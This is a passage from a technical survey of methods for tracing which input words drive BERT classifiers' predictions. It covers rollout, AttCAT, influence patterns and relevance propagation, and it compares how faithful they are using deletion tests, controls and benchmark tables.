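2. In every layer except the last, keep only links that score more than .4 of that layer's highest score.
3. Start with the token whose links to other tokens have the largest total over all layers. Go down through the layers and add each new token that a kept link connects to the tree.
4. Link [CLS] to every token in the tree.

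The construction adds [CLS] last rather than working backwards from it. Hao and colleagues treat the last layer differently because nearly all of its links from [CLS] had positive scores. For one positive film review, the tree connected the words in "seldom has a movie so closely" to "has" and those in "the spirit of a man and his work" to "spirit". Both "has" and "spirit" then connected to "matched", which connected to [CLS].

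In the two-layer example, the tree starts at "good", whose links total .150, compared with .105 for [CLS]. Only the link to "not" passes the layer 1 threshold, so the tree runs from "not" to "good" to [CLS]. The tree correctly shows that "not" reached the classifier through the position of "good", but a reader could easily mistake "good" for a word that supported the negative label.

The tests on BERT-base covered MNLI, RTE, SST-2 and MRPC. Removing the two highest-scoring heads from every layer caused an extreme drop in accuracy, while keeping only those heads gave nearly 97%, higher than the full model's accuracy on any class in the four tasks. Hao and colleagues scored the heads by their effect on the correct label, so the selection probably corrected some of the model's mistakes, and the 97% figure overstates how much of BERT's own reasoning those heads contain.

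In a fairer test, Hao and colleagues ranked the heads once, on 200 held-out examples, and used that ranking for all texts. With 10% of the heads left, accuracy on MNLI was about 60%, compared with about 40% for an older gradient-based ranking. They also used the scores to mislead the model, by extracting the words joined by the highest-scoring links and inserting them into other texts. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence cut accuracy on MNLI's entailment class from 82.9% to 0.8%.

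### Adding up signed scores for hidden states

AttCAT (Attentive Class Activation Tokens), a method from 2022, applies the gradient to hidden states and uses attention only as a multiplier. Qiang, Pan and colleagues, in *AttCAT*, score token $i$ by

$$\mathrm{AttCAT}_i = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}_h\big[\alpha_i^l \cdot (\nabla h_i^l \odot h_i^l)\big]$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, $\nabla h_i^l$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to it, and $\alpha_i^l$ is the token's attention weights. The method keeps negative values instead of setting them to zero, and a single backward pass computes the gradients for every layer.

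When the sentence "i do not like this movie" was explained for the negative class, "not" scored .72 and "like" scored −.37. These signs make sense, and the example closely resembles the two-layer one. The other scores are harder to interpret, since "this" scored −.27, nearly as strong as "like".

Qiang and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring words in steps of 10% and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability. The QQP task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

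| | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | Amazon | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw attention** | .331 | .143 | .138 | .384 | .394 | .298 |
| **Rollout** | .286 | .139 | .151 | .324 | .277 | .331 |
| **Attention × gradient** | .351 | .143 | .159 | .346 | .439 | .310 |
| **Relevance × gradient** | .354 | .145 | .130 | .415 | .434 | .421 |
| **AttCAT without attention** | .352 | .134 | .157 | .409 | .421 | .406 |
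| **AttCAT** | .371 | .139 | .164 | .457 | .473 | .528 |

The "relevance × gradient" row is the earlier relevance propagation method of Chefer and colleagues. AttCAT comes first on every dataset except QQP, where it ties with rollout and all the methods are close. Its lead is large on IMDB and small on SST-2 and MNLI.

Another test measured the rank correlation between each method's word scores for the predicted class and its scores for the other classes, with lower values counted as better. On SST-2, the correlation was .018 for AttCAT and .336 for relevance × gradient. This test can detect a method that ignores the class, but random scores would also give a correlation of about zero, so a low value doesn't show that the class-specific scores are right.

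AttCAT has two weaknesses as a trace. First, it gives the whole score of a deep state to the token at that position, although by then the state also contains information from other words. In the example, the state at "good" after layer 1 would add nothing to the score of "good", because the effects of the two words cancel there. Second, every word position scores zero in the last layer, because the classifier uses only [CLS] and the gradient for every other final state is therefore zero. Qiang and colleagues' scores for the film sentence do fade to .00 in that layer. The classifier's design is enough to explain the last-layer scores, though they attribute the fading to deep states becoming more alike.

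### Searching for the routes with most influence

Influence patterns also follow routes, but use gradients instead of attention weights. In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) calculate a route's influence by multiplying the gradients along its steps. By the chain rule, the influences of all routes from a word add up to the word's total gradient.

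There are far too many routes to compare them all, so the search is greedy. It starts with every route from one input word to the output. At the first layer, it picks the position through which the most influence passes and keeps only the routes through that position, then repeats this at each later layer. A second search decides whether each step went through one of the attention heads or through the residual connection, which the paper calls a skip connection. If the word's total influence on the chosen score is negative, the search looks for the most negative routes, which preserves the sign of the influence.

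To reduce saturation, Lu and colleagues average the gradients along a path from the [MASK] input vector to the actual input vector. The search takes far more gradient calculations than one backward pass because it compares many candidates for every word at every layer. It can miss the best route, and it keeps only one position per layer even if a word's influence spreads over several.

Across a sentiment task and several grammar tasks, 75.4% of the head-or-residual steps were residual connections. Random choice would have picked them 8% to 11% of the time, depending on the number of heads. Comparing the residual connection with each head separately, rather than with all of them together, slightly favours it, but Kobayashi and colleagues also measured a high residual share, about .81. Much of a word's influence on the prediction therefore bypasses the attention weights.

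For sentiment, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2 and took 220 short sentences. They set every hidden state outside the positive patterns to zero and measured accuracy again:

| States kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **All (the original model)** | .92 |
| **Influence patterns** | .97 |
| **Routes with the largest product of attention weights** | .47 |
| **Random** | .52 |

The .97 probably has the same cause as Hao and colleagues' 97%. Keeping only the patterns that helped the right answer removes evidence against it. Still, the attention routes did no better than random routes with the same number of states. When the test also restricted which heads and residual connections could pass information, accuracy was .86. Replacing each chosen residual connection with all of the layer's heads lowered accuracy to .48.

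A route can be enough to produce the right label while carrying only a small share of the total positive influence. On the sentiment task, the patterns contained only 7% of that influence, and 1% when they also specified the attention head or residual connection. On the grammar tasks, the figures were 22% to 33% and 14% to 21%. Sentiment seems to reach the output by many routes, so a diagram of the best one leaves out most of the influence.

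Two of the sentences end in "not good" and "not bad", and BERT classified both correctly. In "not good", the routes from the two words didn't meet inside the model, and "not" had much more influence towards the negative label than "good" did. In "not bad", the two routes met in an inner layer. "Not" counted against the correct positive label, while "bad" had a large influence in its favour. Lu and colleagues suggest that BERT treats "not" as a negative word by default and as a negation only when a negative adjective follows. Two sentences are too few to establish this, and seeing the pattern required a trace that distinguishes positive from negative influence.

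### Relevance propagation and conservation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the numbers that produced it, then divides those shares again in the layer below, down to the input. For a linear layer, each input gets a share proportional to what it added:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

If two inputs add 3 and −2 to make 1, and that 1 has a relevance of 1, they get 3 and −2. The total stays the same, and this property is called conservation:

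$$\sum_i R_i^{(\text{input})} = \cdots = \sum_i R_i^{(\text{layer } l)} = \cdots = y_c$$

In the two-layer example, with the attention weights held fixed, the negative logit of .105 divides as follows:

| Relevance at | [CLS] | not | good | [SEP] | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Final [CLS] state** | .105 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .105 |
| **States after layer 1** | .0275 | .070 | 0 | .0075 | .105 |
| **Input tokens** | 0 | .295 | −.190 | 0 | .105 |

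The last row matches DecompX's result. The position of "good" again has a total of zero after layer 1, but LRP tracks each number in the vector separately. It therefore passes +.15 down to "not" and −.15 down to "good", both of which the weighted attention matrices lost. Conservation also gives the scores a scale, because each one is a part of the logit. It doesn't guarantee that the logit is divided correctly, since many divisions add up to the same total.

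*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early use of LRP on Transformers, ranked attention heads by relevance. It stopped before the input, so it gave no scores for words. Its scores also barely depend on the class. When Qiang and colleagues applied this approach to BERT's last layer, the rankings for different classes had correlations of .86 to .97.

Chefer and colleagues were the first to combine relevance with gradients for a complete trace, in the paper that preceded their simpler rule. They start with a relevance of 1 for the class and propagate it down to every attention matrix. They then replace the attention weights in the trace with relevance:

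$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^+$$

and multiply these matrices over the layers. The `+` removes negative values, so the result is class-specific but unsigned. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) is a variant that emphasises the relevance passing through heads it has identified as important.

The residual connection makes the propagation unstable. If the attention output is 10 and the residual is −9, the sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 10 and −9. Over many layers, these shares can grow very large. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale them, here to 10/19 and 9/19. The total is still 1, but the residual, which opposed the output, now has positive relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* criticises this rescaling for imposing conservation afterwards, and Achtibat and colleagues left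 the method out of their tests because of numerical instability.

Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on 1,600 film reviews and compared each method's top 10 to 80 tokens with the passages that people had marked as reasons for the label. Their method's tokens overlapped most with those passages at every number of tokens tested. This overlap measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because BERT may have used different words than the readers did. The deletion results in Qiang and colleagues' table are better evidence of faithfulness, and they show Chefer and colleagues' method beating rollout on every dataset except MNLI.

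In a test on images, Chefer and colleagues also tried using only the layer nearest the output, without multiplying the layers. Accuracy at outlining objects fell from 79.7% to 78.3%, compared with 60.3% when they used a layer near the input. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from combining relevance and gradients, so tracing through the layers added little.

### Rules made for attention

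In an attention layer, the softmax and the multiplication of attention weights by value vectors don't fit the basic LRP rule. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons plain gradients explain Transformers badly. Its version of LRP, now usually called CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the normalisation's standard deviation as constants, so all relevance passes through the value vectors.

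AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues, also follows relevance into the attention weights. When a weight multiplies a value, each gets half of the product's relevance. The weight's half passes through the softmax by the rule

$$R_i^{\text{score}} = x_i\Big(R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is the attention score before the softmax and $s_i$ is the weight after it. From there it goes to the queries and keys. AttnLRP can therefore credit a word that changed where a head attended, which CP-LRP, DecompX and rollout all miss.

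The softmax rule does not strictly conserve relevance. If all the attention scores in a row are zero, softmax still gives equal weights, so the output can't be due to the scores, and the rule passes no relevance back to them. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the missing relevance to a hidden bias. The biases in BERT's linear layers also absorb relevance, so the word scores seldom add up exactly to the logit.

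Both versions preserve the signs of the scores and take about as much computation as one backward pass. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods*, running the model with certain quantities detached from the gradient calculation, then multiplying the resulting gradient by the input vectors, gives the same scores. On BERT-base, this nearly halved the time that AttnLRP's original library needed.

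Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP and other methods on film reviews with LLaMA 2, a decoder. They removed tokens from most to least relevant, then in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. AttnLRP scored 2.50, CP-LRP 1.72, Chefer and colleagues' simpler rule 1.61, and rollout −0.64, which was worse than random.

The results for BERT are less clear. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* had BERT-base predict whether a masked verb was singular or plural, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. The subject was among them in 77.5% of cases for AttnLRP and 68.8% for CP-LRP, but the size of the gradient alone also reached 77.5%. The signs of the scores did badly in another test, which counted a score as correct if it was positive for the subject, or zero or negative for any other word. AttnLRP was right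 for 37.6% of tokens and random scores for 50%. The paper attributes this result to the test's assumption. That explanation is reasonable, since other words can help to predict a verb, but it also means the test provides no evidence that the signs are reliable.

The most direct evidence on BERT classification comes from You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on two film review datasets, masked one token at a time, and compared the change in the logit with each method's scores. The "gap" columns show how much higher the logit stays when the least relevant tokens are removed first than when the most relevant are.

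| | SST: correlation | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Integrated gradients** | −.05 | .12 | .00 | −.72 |
| **Rollout** | .08 | .35 | .04 | 1.47 |
| **AttnLRP** | .22 | .83 | .25 | 6.36 |
| **CP-LRP** | .52 | .79 | .26 | 6.75 |
| **Masking one token at a time** | 1.00 | .78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Both LRP versions do far better than rollout. CP-LRP agrees much more closely with single-token masking on SST than AttnLRP does, although it ignores the queries and keys. When You and colleagues switched AttnLRP to fixed attention weights one layer at a time, the gain was largest in the middle and later layers. They attribute this to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on a gradient at one point. If the attention scores are large but similar, the weights are nearly even and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of removing a word.

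The half-and-half rule can assign different relevances to the same numbers depending on the order in which a program multiplies them. Take the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the numbers get relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Both programs compute the same function, and setting any one of the numbers to zero would lower the result by 24. You et al. found the same effect in a small network without softmax. Regrouping the multiplications changed AttnLRP's scores, and the two sets correlated at only .79. BERT's softmax prevents this exact regrouping, but the example shows that the scores can depend on how someone wrote the program.

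In 2025, *Revisiting LRP* pointed out that existing versions of LRP ignore the relevance of positional encodings, which violates conservation. This applies to BERT too, since a score for the token vector alone leaves out the position vector's contribution. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) propagates relevance through the graph of operations that PyTorch-style software already builds for gradients, so a new architecture doesn't need its own implementation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to find which variables matter to a forecasting model. It averages the absolute scores over many inputs, which discards the signs.

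## Checking a trace by changing the input

The tracing methods give different results for the importance of "not" and "good" in the two-layer example. To find out which trace of a real model is faithful, one can remove words from the text, run the model again and measure how the prediction changes.

Published comparisons don't always check a trace by changing the input. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compared rollout, integrated gradients and SHAP on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier by inspecting the highlighted tokens. It counted a method as faithful if those tokens would plausibly influence the prediction, so it judged plausibility rather than faithfulness.

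### Removing words and measuring the change

Blank-out, which Abnar and Zuidema used to test rollout, replaces one token at a time and records the change in the probability of the class. Two other measures treat the top of the ranking as a group. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define them as follows. Let $s(x)$ be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the text $x$, and let $R$ be the set of top-ranked tokens. Then

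$$\mathrm{comp}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{suff}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

where $x^{\setminus R}$ is the text without those tokens and $x^{R}$ is the text with only those tokens. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the prediction should suffer when the important words go. Sufficiency should be low, because the important words alone should support the prediction. The class stays fixed throughout, even if the model prefers another one for the altered text.

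Suppose a classifier gives the negative label a probability of .92 for the review "Johanson's film was not good." A trace ranks "not" and "good" highest, and masking both lowers the probability to .55. Comprehensiveness is then .37. If the two words alone give .89, sufficiency is .03.

Whether .37 is a lot depends on what masking two other tokens would do. The review has nine tokens between [CLS] and [SEP], which makes 36 pairs, few enough to try them all. With invented but plausible numbers:

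| Tokens masked | Pairs | Probability of "negative" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"not" and "good"** | 1 | .55 | .37 |
| **"not" and another token** | 7 | .12 | .80 |
| **"good" and another token** | 7 | .84 | .08 |
| **Neither word** | 21 | .90 | .02 |

Masking a random pair lowers the probability by .19 on average, which is less than masking the trace's pair does. But masking any of seven other pairs lowers it more. With only "not" masked, the model classifies the remaining text as praise, and masking "good" as well removes that praise.

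Comprehensiveness for the top two tokens also ignores their order. A deletion curve accounts for order by recording the probability after each token is masked in turn. The probabilities are .92, .84 and .55 if a trace ranks "good" first, and .92, .12 and .55 if it ranks "not" first. The average drop from .92 over the two steps is .225 for the first trace and .585 for the second, although both have a comprehensiveness of .37.

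Most papers remove tokens in steps of 10% and report either the average fall in probability, where higher is better, or the area under the probability curve, where lower is better. Some also remove the lowest-ranked tokens first, which should change the prediction as little as possible if the trace is good.

For the fine-tuned model loaded earlier, one text without padding, and a trace with one score per token, the code is short:

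```python
ids = batch["input_ids"]
words = [i for i, t in enumerate(ids[0].tolist())
         if t not in tokenizer.all_special_ids]

def prob(positions):                 # probability after masking
    new = ids.clone()
    for i in positions:
        new[0, i] = tokenizer.mask_token_id
    with torch.no_grad():
        return model(input_ids=new).logits.softmax(-1)[0, target].item()

order = sorted(words, key=lambda i: -trace[i].item())
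k = 2
comp = prob([]) - prob(order[:k])
suff = prob([]) - prob(order[k:])
chance = [prob([]) - prob(random.sample(words, k)) for _ in range(200)]
```

Comprehensiveness is negative when the model becomes more confident without the supposedly important words. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) takes this as a sign that the scores may be unfaithful. However, an unsigned trace such as rollout may have correctly found a word that counted against the label, which lowers its comprehensiveness. It is fairer to compare unsigned scores with the size of the change, regardless of direction.

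### Controls

The minimum control is a random ranking of the tokens. A stricter control is to rank them by the raw [CLS] attention row from the last layer, which takes almost no computation. A trace through twelve layers adds nothing unless it does better than this second ranking.

Another control changes the model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe two versions. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and the other retrains the model on shuffled labels. The scores should change substantially in both cases, since otherwise they don't depend on what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey stress that passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient.

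Traces made only from attention weights always fail part of this check. Randomising the classification layer changes the predictions but can't change a rollout, flow or strongest-link trace, because none of them uses that layer.

Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, ran a related check on BERT-base by comparing each method's ranking of tokens for one class with its ranking for another. The rank correlation was 1.00 for raw attention and rollout on all four datasets. It was below .05 for attention times gradient, which Han and colleagues count as a pass. But in their deletion tests, attention times gradient did far worse than a random ranking would.

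### Texts where the answer is known

Planting a shortcut is the most direct way to create a known answer to check a trace against. One adds a rare word to the training texts of one class, fine-tunes the model, and then inserts the word into texts of the other class to confirm that the model has learned the shortcut. If the predicted labels flip, a faithful trace should rank the planted word at or near the top.

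*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) developed a protocol of this kind for text classifiers, including BERT. It found that how well the methods perform depends on the task, and that a single planted word is too easy a test to predict how a method will do on more complex shortcuts. For BERT, a rule that requires two words together would imitate "not good" better than a single word would.

The known answer can also be that no word matters. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas. The models had nothing to learn and classified at chance level, so over many texts the highest-scoring token should fall on every position equally often. Kamp and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds and measured the distance from an even spread,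 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| BERT, bias towards certain positions | "table", "the" and "." | Full stops and commas | 18 punctuation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size of the gradient** | .39 | .53 | .44 |
| **Gradient × input** | .18 | .37 | .30 |
| **Integrated gradients** | .15 | .11 | .23 |
| **LIME** | .15 | .23 | .24 |

The gradient by itself was the most biased of the six methods tested on BERT. The methods explained the same models, so the differences in bias must come from the methods.

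Kamp and colleagues then used the third dataset to check whether comprehensiveness and sufficiency would reveal the bias. Comprehensiveness was between .00 and .01 for every method, and sufficiency was between −.07 and .00. The models hardly respond to any token, so removing one changes almost nothing. A deletion test therefore needs a model that depends on its input. Kamp and colleagues did not test traces built from attention, but the same design would suit such traces well.

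### What deletion tests get wrong

**Masked text is unlike the training data.** BERT's pre-training texts had some masked tokens, but never 80% of their words masked, and ordinary fine-tuning uses no masks. A fall in probability may therefore reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of evidence. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) found that repeated masking moves a model's internal vectors outside their usual range. It also found that removing top-ranked tokens one after another can closely resemble an adversarial attack, in which someone alters words to make the model misclassify a text. A model that is robust to such attacks may get low deletion scores for that reason alone, so comparing two models by these scores is risky.

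*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that sufficiency has the same problem. It is probably worse there, because measuring sufficiency removes most of the text. Tests on a decoder in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) suggest that erasing tokens or hiding them from attention doesn't avoid the problem either.

Another option is to remove the top-ranked tokens from all the data, train a new model, and see how much accuracy it loses compared with random removal. Sarpong and Commey call this one of the more defensible tests, since the new model has seen texts with gaps. It requires a full training run for every method and removal level. It also measures something slightly different, because the new model can learn to use words that the original ignored.

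The result depends on how a word is removed. Deleting "not" from the review leaves "Johanson's film was good", which is fluent and clearly positive. Replacing it with [MASK] leaves a gap that could hold "very" or "not". Deletion also moves every later word one position to the left.

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) compared rollout on a Transformer with a gradient-based method on three other networks, using pictures of defects on silicon wafers. When they filled the removed regions with zeros, rollout had an area under the deletion curve of .211, against .432 to .525 for the others, so it looked much more faithful. When they blurred the regions instead, the order reversed. They conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the combination of model, explanation method and replacement.

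**Blank-out underrates redundant words.** Suppose a classifier gives "An awful, terrible film" a probability of .97 for the negative label. Masking either adjective lowers this only to .96, because the other is enough, but masking both lowers it to .50. Blank-out therefore gives each adjective a score of only .01, although the prediction depends entirely on the pair.

Redundancy can also make comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank traces differently. Suppose masking "film" leaves .94, "film" alone gives .50, and "awful" alone gives .95. Comprehensiveness is .03 for "film" and .01 for "awful", so a trace that ranks "film" first scores better on it. Sufficiency, where lower is better, is .47 for "film" and .02 for "awful", so a trace that ranks "awful" first scores better.

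Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three measures: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity asks whether the scores predict the size of the change. For word removal, it is the average over random sets $R$ of

$$\Big(\sum_{i \in R} \phi_i - \big[s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})\big]\Big)^2$$

where $\phi_i$ is the score of token $i$, and lower is better. In Johanson's review, single masking gives "not" a score of .80 and "good" a score of .08. Together they predict a fall of .88, but the actual fall is .37. No pair of fixed scores can match all three changes, because the effect of each word depends on the other. Infidelity also makes little sense for rollout, whose scores sum to 1 whatever the prediction is. It suits methods such as DecompX and LRP, whose scores are parts of the model's output, if $s$ is the logit instead of the probability.

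Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" leaves open which comparison matters, so the purpose has to determine the measure. Comprehensiveness tests whether a classifier would still reject a comment without a certain word, while sufficiency tests whether that word alone is enough for a rejection.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Several of the corrected traces are well regarded largely because they agree with gradients. This agreement should not count as proof of faithfulness, for three reasons.

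Gradients are an imperfect reference for checking a trace. First, they can miss a saturated effect. For example, they may be close to zero for both "awful" and "terrible" when the two words appear in the same sentence. Second, the gradients may be wrong. In You and colleagues' tests, integrated gradients were almost unrelated to the effects of masking single tokens, so a trace that matched them perfectly would have been no better. Gradient times input, the reference in GlobEnc's main test, favoured certain positions in Kamp and colleagues' random data. Third, many traces contain gradients of the same class score, so they will tend to agree with a gradient-based reference even where both are wrong.

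Agreement among a larger group of methods is only slightly more informative. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared the 20 highest-scoring tokens from five methods, including attention times gradient, on a newer encoder. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens two lists share divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two lists combined. Two lists of 20 with ten tokens in common score 10/30, or .33. The methods agreed well on medical categories that the model classified accurately and much less on ambiguous ones. Low agreement may therefore be a useful warning about a prediction, but the study doesn't test whether the shared tokens caused the prediction.

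Disagreement between methods does not prove that one of them is wrong. Sarpong and Commey point out that two methods may define the absence of a word differently, for example as a [MASK] vector in one and a vector of zeros in the other. Their scores then measure different things. Still, an outlier deserves some suspicion. In Kamp and colleagues' artificial tests, the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position bias, for both models and all three datasets.

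### A procedure

These steps check a tracing method on a particular classifier:

1. Choose the class score, the replacement and the removal levels before looking at any results. Take a few hundred held-out texts and include some that the model gets wrong.
2. Join the scores of word pieces and mask whole words. Leave [CLS] and [SEP] in place.
3. Compute deletion curves in both directions, and sufficiency at two or three levels.
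4. Do the same for random rankings and for the raw last-layer [CLS] row. Use the same texts, so that you can compare the methods text by text.
5. Repeat step 3 with a second replacement, such as deletion or a random word from the training data. Discard any conclusion that depends on the replacement.
6. Trace a copy of the model with random weights and check that the rankings change.
7. Fine-tune another copy with a planted shortcut that needs two words, and check where the trace ranks them.

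A method can pass all these checks and still fail on one text. If a single prediction matters, you can mask its top words one at a time and then in combination, as in the table for Johanson's review. Five words give only 31 combinations.

### Deletion tests on BERT classifiers

*On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (Wu and Ong, 2021) compared four ways of scoring words in BERT models fine-tuned on four sentiment datasets: the size of the gradient, gradient times input, LRP, and a trace that passes relevance down through the attention weights and ignores the residual connection. The test deleted words from correctly classified texts, highest scores first. Deleting by the first three scores reduced accuracy by similar amounts, while the attention trace did little better than random deletion. The attention trace is essentially rollout with a residual share of zero, the setting that put "not"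 furthest ahead in the two-layer example. That example was invented to show how rollout works, so its result is not evidence that this setting works well.

The attention trace was nevertheless stable, so a trace can be reproducible without being faithful. When Wu and Ong retrained the models from a different random start, the attention trace's scores correlated with the earlier ones at .73 to .85, only slightly less than for the other methods. They also found strong correlations between datasets for all four methods.

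Han and colleagues provide a more recent and much larger comparison, of twelve methods on BERT-base. They removed 10% to 90% of the tokens from 2,000 test texts in each dataset, or from the whole set for SST-2. They do not report a random ranking, but we can work out a baseline from their figures, because removing tokens from the top or the bottom of a random ranking has the same effect on average. The table therefore shows the average fall when the highest-ranked tokens are removed first, minus the fall when the lowest-ranked are removed first, so a random ranking would score about 0.

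| | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw attention, last layer** | .291 | .319 | .137 | .177 |
| **Rollout** | .161 | .152 | −.044 | .213 |
| **Attention × gradient** | −.653 | −.615 | −.572 | −.634 |
| **Relevance × gradient** | .372 | .410 | .217 | .397 |
| **AttCAT** | .449 | .407 | .256 | .525 |
| **Contrast-CAT** | .645 | .639 | .507 | .691 |

Rollout is slightly worse than random on SST-2 and beats the raw last-layer row only on IMDB. The methods that use the class score do much better, with one clear exception.

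Attention times gradient scores so far below zero that its ranking must contain a lot of information, but in the wrong order. Removing its lowest-ranked tokens first lowered the probability by .681 on SST-2 and .707 on Amazon, more than removing Contrast-CAT's highest-ranked tokens first did (.654 and .703). Testing only one order of removal would have made the method look useless. The most likely explanation for the reversed ranking is a sign error in the code, for example from taking the gradient of the loss instead of the class score.

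Contrast-CAT, Han and colleagues' own method, changes AttCAT by subtracting a reference state from each hidden state. The references come from training texts for which the model gives the explained class a probability below .001. The method makes 30 traces with different references, runs a deletion test on each, and averages the ones with the largest falls. Its lead is impressive but hard to interpret, because the traces are selected with nearly the same test used to evaluate them. With randomly chosen references, the fall on SST-2 was .433, lower than AttCAT's .461. A fair comparison would also select from 30 AttCAT variants, or evaluate both methods with a different replacement in the deletion test.

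### Comparisons with words that people marked

The two most relevant studies from 2026 measure plausibility by scoring traces against words that people marked as reasons for the label. Their rankings differ from those in deletion tests.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to detect biased wording in 2,762 sentences from US news outlets. Experts had marked the words that made a sentence biased, an average of 1.72 tokens per biased sentence. The scores below are the probability that a marked token ranks above an unmarked one, so .5 is chance. In the "supervised" rows, an extra training term pushed the last layer's [CLS] attention towards the marked words.

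| | Last-layer [CLS] row | Rollout | Last-layer attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT-base** | .523 | .497 | .583 |
| **BERT-base, supervised** | .476 | .506 | .566 |
| **BERT-large** | .554 | .515 | .621 |
| **BERT-large, supervised** | .487 | .496 | .535 |
| **RoBERTa-base** | .492 | .426 | .687 |
| **RoBERTa-base, supervised** | .575 | .465 | .674 |
| **RoBERTa-large** | .470 | .484 | .620 |
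| **RoBERTa-large, supervised** | .512 | .522 | .661 |

Chen and colleagues write that no method consistently dominates, but attention times gradient has the highest average in all eight rows. The scores vary a lot between sentences, with standard deviations of .16 to .32. Training BERT's [CLS] attention to match the experts worsened the match on test sentences, though it helped RoBERTa.

A separate test of faithfulness used attention heads instead of tokens. The researchers masked the marked words, ran the model, and restored the original outputs of up to 30 heads to see how much of the prediction came back. Restoring more heads generally recovered more of the prediction, but RoBERTa-large recovered little even with 30. Models whose traces matched the experts well did not consistently recover more. This supports treating plausibility and faithfulness as separate properties, but it doesn't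 show which of the three traces is most faithful, because the test didn't use their rankings.

In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network, ExpNet, to predict the marked words from BERT-base's attention. For each token, ExpNet takes 24 attention weights from the last layer: in each of the 12 heads, the weight [CLS] gives the token and the weight the token gives [CLS]. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these into a score between 0 and 1. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third, using only texts that BERT classified correctly. People marked the words for HateXplain and all the test sets, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked the training texts for SST-2 and CoLA, a test of grammaticality.

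The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the method's selected tokens that people had also marked and the share of human-marked tokens that the method selected.

| | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random selection** | .258 | .387 | .293 |
| **Raw attention, last layer** | .327 | .353 | .362 |
| **Rollout** | .133 | .347 | .356 |
| **Integrated gradients** | .287 | .342 | .345 |
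| **AttCAT** | .280 | .345 | .340 |
| **Chefer and colleagues' simpler rule** | .350 | .354 | .391 |
| **Best of 12 existing methods** | .350 | .356 | .396 |
| **ExpNet** | .398 | .468 | .473 |

ExpNet scores highest on every task, which is unsurprising because it is the only method trained on marked words. Random selection beats all 12 existing methods on CoLA, where their scores range only from .323 to .356, so the task barely separates them.

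A stronger reason not to treat ExpNet's scores as a trace of the prediction is that ExpNet can score well using weights that have no influence on the output. These are the 12 weights that a token gives to [CLS], which lie outside the last layer's [CLS] row. On HateXplain, a version of ExpNet that used only these weights scored .503, higher than the full network's .473. The network had evidently learned to recognise the kind of word that people mark. Mihaila is open about the aim, describing the results as explanations aligned with annotators' reasoning. ExpNet takes little compute to run, so a deletion test would be worth doing.

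### Where the rankings agree and where they reverse

The most consistent result comes from three studies that compared rollout with the raw last-layer row by removing tokens from BERT-base's input on the same four datasets. The table shows rollout's average fall minus raw attention's, so a negative number means that the tokens identified by raw attention were more important.

| | SST-2 | Amazon | Yelp | IMDB |
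|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qiang and colleagues** | −.045 | −.060 | −.117 | +.033 |
| **Azarkhalili and Libbrecht** | −.026 | −.049 | −.123 | +.025 |
| **Han and colleagues** | −.057 | −.097 | −.130 | +.004 |

The direction is the same in all three studies for every dataset. The studies are not fully independent, because Han and colleagues used Qiang and colleagues' code for their baselines. It is unclear why IMDB differs. The length of its reviews does not seem to explain it, because many Yelp reviews are also long, and rollout does worst on Yelp.

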